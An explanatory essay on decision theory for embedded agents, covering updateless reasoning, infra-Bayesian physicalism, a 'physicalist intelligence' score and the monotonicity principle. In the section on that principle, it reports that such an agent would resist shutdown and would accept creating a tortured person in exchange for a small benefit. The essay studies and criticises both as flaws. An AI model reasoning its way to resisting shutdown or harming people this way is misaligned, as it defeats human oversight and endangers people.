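One reader of Demski's 2024 essay doubted that UDT would preserve itself under realistic conditions. The reader argued that a person's decision about how to program an AI is linked mainly to the decisions of other evolved beings, while the AI's decision a thousand years later is linked mainly to those of other superintelligences. The programmer may not want the AI to act on links that the programmer doesn't share. Demski replied that a theorem could exclude such cases by assumption, but the reader thought this was too much to assume in practice.

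Even a complete theorem wouldn't show that an agent's prior is good, because an agent whose prior strongly favored Snarks would also see no reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues recognize that this problem matters most for mathematical beliefs, because an agent with limited computing power starts with what they call a "terrible" prior, in which those beliefs can be almost arbitrary.

They illustrate what they want with a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 after heads and may give $100 after tails. Nobody knows how biased the coin is, and all degrees of bias are equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches some practice tosses. If it sees 20 heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 21/22, or about 95%.

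- If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing exactly this evidence, paying is worthwhile only when heads has a probability below 10/11, or about 91%. UDT therefore refuses.
- If Omega instead averages over all the evidence the agent might have seen, UDT pays, as it would for a fair coin.

UDT acts as if it had updated exactly when Omega's prediction takes the evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, so that it would replace its early guesses as its mathematics improved, unless something in the problem made them worth keeping. They conjecture that certain extra conditions on the agent's beliefs would achieve this, but it isn't yet clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

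### Different rules for physics and mathematics

Another participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought that no general solution could exist, because an agent that updates may learn something it would have been better off ignoring, while one that doesn't may be stuck with its first beliefs forever. The participant suggested studying which updates are likely to be dangerous in the real world instead of searching for a universal formula. Demski answered that an agent can pay Omega some of the time to get part of both benefits. The participant replied that the agent still has to choose one or the other each time.

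Kosoy joined the discussion in December 2025 and agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and still learn. Kosoy compared this conflict to the one between caution and experiment. An agent that avoids every action that is risky under its prior will miss some opportunities, because it never finds out which of those actions are safe.

Kosoy holds that an agent should remain updateless about physics but learn about mathematics. A physical experiment may be fatal, while an agent can safely run as many calculations as it has time for, provided their side effects don't matter. The child machine of 2014 relied on the same condition.

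In the weekly mugging, an agent that follows this position would keep paying if Omega flipped a physical coin. If Omega instead used the same digit of π every week, the agent would eventually stop, but Kosoy expects it to keep paying if Omega used a new digit each time. By itself, the position doesn't seem to remove the influence of Snarks or lizards, since they belong to hypotheses about the physical universe. Kosoy has a formal criterion for learning about mathematics and believes it implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, but has left the proof to future work.

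## Physicalist intelligence, the later replacement

The second updateless measure relies on proof lengths, and under some priors it gives its top score to programs that can't learn. In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which drops both the proofs and the plain updateless way of comparing policies. Its score for programs, called physicalist intelligence, depends on how rarely a random policy would do as well as the program.

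### A towel over the camera

AIXI can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because they don't specify what its camera will show. It has to add "bridge rules" that translate between, for example, quantum fields and pixels. Kosoy described one consequence to Daniel Filan (2022), in *14*, an episode of a podcast on AI alignment research. If somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black, AIXI will take seriously the idea that physics works differently from then on, because "all pixels are black" is very simple to describe in terms of its observations. A physicist would dismiss this idea because it requires a law of nature that singles out one camera.

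Suppose the exception adds 10 bits to a hypothesis about pixels. AIXI then gives that hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. If picking out the camera in terms of particles takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis that states the exception in those terms gets only about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the weight of ordinary physics.

Physicalist hypotheses describe the universe without reference to an observer. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. It expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. Kosoy's second measure also described physical universes without reference to an observer, but it had no rule for finding the agent in them.

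### Hypotheses that leave some things open

"Infra-Bayesian" means that each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Within each hypothesis, the agent scores a policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy. It then averages the scores across hypotheses, using the weights in its prior, and picks the policy with the highest average. Maximin could not rank policies when applied across all computable environments, but here the worst case is taken only within each hypothesis.

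Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern, and the agent knows nothing about those on odd days. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when two-thirds of them are zeros, it may never learn the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the pattern and allow every possible distribution for the odd bits. If the true distribution is one the hypothesis allows, the agent's expected utility is at least as high as in the worst case it planned for.

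Such hypotheses suit an agent inside the world, because the agent is smaller than its universe and can't hold a complete description of it. In physicalism, each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A complete list of the programs' outputs is called a computational universe. Only one list is correct, but an agent that hasn't done all the calculations has to consider others, including some in which a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 42.

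### Which programs does a universe run?

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 to explain what it means for a universe to run a computation. If the physical facts are consistent with both 16 and 42 as answers, nothing in the universe depends on the answer. Nobody has entered the problem into a working calculator, worked it out mentally or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the physical facts are consistent only with 63, the universe has run the computation somewhere.

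Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform turns this idea into a calculation. In the simplest case, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. Suppose the output affects the color of a lamp.

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

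Suppose the output is 0. In some cases, the lamp's color may not depend on the program. Changing the output to 1 would leave the color the same in these cases, so for each color, their probability can't exceed the probability of that color when the output is 1. Their probability is therefore at most 0.2 for red and at most 0.3 for green. Adding these, the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most 0.5, so the probability that it does is at least 0.5.

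In general, the greatest probability that the program isn't running equals the overlap between the two distributions. If the lamp behaves identically for both outputs, the universe may not be running the program. If one output always gives red and the other always green, the program is certainly running.

With more programs, the bridge transform adds a third item to each pair of a computational universe and a physical state. This is the set of computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. It has to meet two conditions:

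1. The set contains the actual outputs.
2. If one replaces the actual outputs with others in the set, and discards the cases where the replacement isn't in the set, the resulting probabilities are still ones that the hypothesis allows.

(Strictly, the hypotheses also contain distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, which is what remains after one discards cases.)

This method needs sets of distributions. If the agent instead had a single distribution that gave each output a probability of 1/2, changing some of the 0s to 1s would raise the probability of the output 1 above 1/2, which would contradict the hypothesis. The program would then count as running even if it had no effect on the lamp. Kosoy notes that with ordinary hypotheses, more or less every program is always running.

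A universe can pass the test without containing a computer. In the mugging with an absent agent, Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent's program would have done after tails, so the universe counts as running that program even though nobody there has built the agent.

Kosoy and Appel also define goals in terms of computations. The agent tries to minimize a loss function that depends only on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe runs. For example, an agent that likes gliders cares whether the universe computes a Game of Life that contains many of them. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own vocabulary, because the agent no longer needs the physical description once the bridge transform has found the computations. The agent therefore doesn't need to translate its goal when it adopts a new theory of physics.

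### Copies with false memories

To compare policies, the theory has to define what it means to suppose that the agent follows one. In updateless decision theory, it means supposing that the agent's program takes the policy's action after every possible history. Kosoy and Appel reject this definition because, under it, the agent's policy is judged partly by what copies of the agent with false memories do.

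Suppose an agent tries two levers and then has to choose one permanently. One lever always gives a reward and the other never does. A prankster creates copies of the agent whose memories have the results reversed. If the real agent accounts for 0.3 of the expected utility and the copies for 0.7, trusting the record yields 0.3 and choosing against it yields 0.7, so the updateless agent acts against its own evidence. Learning requires an agent to trust its memory, so Kosoy and Appel conclude that no guarantee about learning is possible in such a setting.

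Their alternative holds a policy responsible only for what it does after real histories. A history is real if it meets two conditions:

- The universe ran the agent's program at every earlier point in the history, and the program chose the actions that the history records.
- Any results that the agent got from its computer are correct.

The prankster's copies start in the middle of their supposed histories, so the universe never ran the earlier steps. The copies still exist, but what they do doesn't count for or against any policy. Trusting the record now scores 0.3, and not trusting it scores 0.

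Predictions can still matter, because a predictor's calculations can make a history real. Ogren says physicalist agents follow functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT.

Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. They support it with one result, that a policy's value doesn't depend on what the policy would do after histories its own earlier choices rule out. To check the theory against the older picture of an agent outside the world, they translate an ordinary environment into a physicalist hypothesis. Each policy keeps the same expected loss, as long as nobody simulates the agent. A simulated selfish agent should expect to experience the simulation too.

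### Counting the policies that do as well

Physicalist intelligence is defined as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The program |
| ⌜G⌝ | Its source code |
| G* | The policy that the program actually computes |
| ξ | The baseline, a probability distribution over policies |
| π | A policy drawn at random from the baseline |
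| ζ | The prior over physicalist hypotheses |
| L | The loss function |
| L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) | The expected loss on the supposition that the program with this code follows π |

The score is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the program's policy. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 1 bit if half of all random policies do at least as well, and 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 does.

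This can reverse the ranking an average would give. For example, program A might run mostly in places where almost any behavior works, while program B runs in places where nearly everything fails.

| Program | Expected loss | Random policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| B | 0.6 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |

The 2014 measures would rank A first because it achieves more, whereas physicalist intelligence ranks B first because its policy does much better than most alternatives would in B's position. Υ evaluates every policy in the same environments, so there are no such differences in circumstances to correct for.

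The comparison also cancels out the reward for blank code. The code stays fixed while the policy varies, so if the Snarks reward a robot for containing only zeros, every policy in the comparison benefits equally. The zero program would get a high score only if its behavior were unusually good.

Like Υ, the new score depends on the choice of reference machine, because L_pol is an average over hypotheses weighted by the prior. The choice also affects the baseline if the baseline favors simple policies too, as Kosoy and Appel suggest.

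A baseline of this kind limits how high a program can score. If a policy has a 50-bit description, the chance of drawing it is about 2⁻⁵⁰. The chance of drawing a policy that does at least as well can't be lower, so no program that computes the policy can score much more than 50 bits. One reader raised this problem about a related measure in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). An algorithm that searches exhaustively for good actions can have very short code, so a highly capable program may get a low score. Kosoy agreed and expects a more realistic version to account for running time as well as length.

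### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI has the highest possible Υ, but no agent has the highest possible physicalist intelligence. Every program's score is finite if the baseline gives every computable policy a nonzero probability. An incomputable ideal agent can't have the highest score either, because it has no source code, which a physicalist agent needs to find itself in the universe.

Kosoy and Appel consider giving a program a store of extra data, which could contain answers that no program can calculate. But the data would be part of the agent, so changing them to improve the policy would also change what the agent has to look for in the universe, and this could change which policy is best. An ideal agent would have to be optimal for the code and data that define it, and it isn't obvious that such an agent exists.

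They do expect to be able to prove that programs can have arbitrarily high finite scores. A program can be written with access to its own source code, and it can then search for a policy whose loss is within any chosen margin of the best. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that under physicalism there can be a measure of agency but no ideal agent.

### Why more is never worse

The 2021 bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the lamp example, the probability that the universe runs the program could be anything from 50% to 100%. Kosoy and Appel allow this because a closer look at the universe might reveal small features that depend on the program.

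Combined with worst-case reasoning, this has a disturbing effect on what agents can care about. Suppose a designer writes a loss function for a universe that may contain a happy life, a life of torture, both or neither. In each situation, the agent considers what additional programs might be running and assumes the worst combination.

| What the universe is known to run | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
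|---|---|---|
| Neither life | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The happy life | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The life of torture | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both lives | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent values creating the happy life but sees no harm in creating the life of torture. Under the general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations in the universe can never increase the loss, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome.

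In Kosoy and Appel's construction, a selfish agent's loss is the lowest loss among its copies, so extra copies never hurt. Death is the worst outcome, because a copy that dies early counts as if the rest of its life had gone as badly as possible. Suppose one copy dies when its loss could still have ended up anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and another lives a full life with a loss of 0.5. The dead copy counts as 0.8, so the agent's loss is 0.5. A third copy with a loss of 0.9 would change nothing. Kosoy and Appel note that such an agent would be hard to persuade to shut down.

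People don't seem to have preferences like these, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

1. The principle applies to perfect physicalists, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Describing human values might require a theory of agents that treat their own viewpoint as special even though they live in a physicalist universe.
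2. The formalism is wrong. One could keep only the cases in which as little as possible is running, but this would break the rule that more information never adds possibilities, and probably interfere with learning.
3. Every death is the agent's first, so the agent can't be certain what follows. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it needn't rank death as the worst outcome.
4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

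They also argued that an AI following the principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but it would be limited to those options only if something had already gone badly wrong.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* strongly disagrees. In its main example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about places it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it takes them to be full of identical torture already. One more copy makes almost no difference, while the ice cream is new, so the agent makes the trade. The example relies on the view that repeating exactly the same experience isn't proportionally worse. The post defends this view by describing a computer that double-checks every step of a simulated torture,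 which in effect runs the simulation twice but hardly makes the torture twice as bad.

The post treats the result as a weakness of infra-Bayesianism in general. Kosoy replied that worst-case reasoning leads to it only if one also assumes that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because the assumption makes hypotheses behave well as descriptions of the universe become more detailed. Kosoy conjectured that learning depends on that behavior but didn't know whether it was necessary. The reply's logic seems right, but physicalism still has the problem.

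### A version that allows harm

In April 2025, Ogren published a version without the monotonicity principle, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. It replaces the original "liberal" bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which keeps only the cases where as little as possible is running and adds those needed for consistency. A program now counts as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason it must be running. In the lamp example, the probability becomes exactly 50%.

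A loss function can now treat torture as worse than nothing. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas in the original theory it cared only about the best-off one. The remaining restriction is that a hypothesis can't specify a program's output unless the universe runs the program. For instance, it can't include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 if nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

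The change resembles the second response of 2021, and it has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that physics has no connection with the program, so the program isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. Learning the output has added a possibility that the agent had excluded. The liberal transform avoids this because it never excludes that possibility.

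Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects the fact that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in physicalism. Kosoy and Appel gave up plain updateless counterfactuals because these rule out guarantees about learning, but as of Ogren's post nobody had proved such guarantees for physicalist agents.

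### From behavior back to a goal

The score measures how well a program serves a given goal. Kosoy also uses it in reverse, to infer the goal from the program. If U is a utility function of complexity K(U), and g is the program's score when U is its goal, the probability that the program is pursuing U is proportional to

2^(g − K(U)).

A goal is therefore plausible if it is simple and few random policies would serve it as well as the agent's own policy does. Suppose a heating program's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and the baseline favors simple policies.

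| Possible goal | Complexity of the goal | Score for that goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is fine | 5 bits | 0 bits | −5 |
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | 30 bits | 50 bits | 20 |
| Do exactly what this program does | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 |

The temperature goal is about a million times as probable as the goal of copying the program, since 2²⁰ is about a million. This result depends on the baseline. If all sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no actions were equally likely, an exact copy would occur with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The copying goal would then score 1,000 bits for a 100-bit description and could easily rank first.

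The related measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* infers both the reference machine and the goal. It uses the pair that makes the policy hardest to match with a simpler policy, then subtracts the pair's complexity. Rigging the machine to make doing nothing optimal would add little to the score of a policy that does nothing, because that policy already has a very short description.

Even a perfect agent's behavior doesn't fully determine its goal. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, the functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and starting point. A reader's question showed that this is false. If any utility function is changed to 0 after some action the agent never takes, the agent's policy is still optimal. Kosoy thinks a modified version of the conjecture may hold.

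Kosoy wants to use the method to build an AI that works out what a person values and pursues it more effectively than the person can. But the inference is most reliable when the score is very high, and someone whose behavior is already nearly optimal has little to gain from help. When the score is lower, mistakes about the person's goals could cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better. To address this, Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage the person lacks, such as a faster computer.
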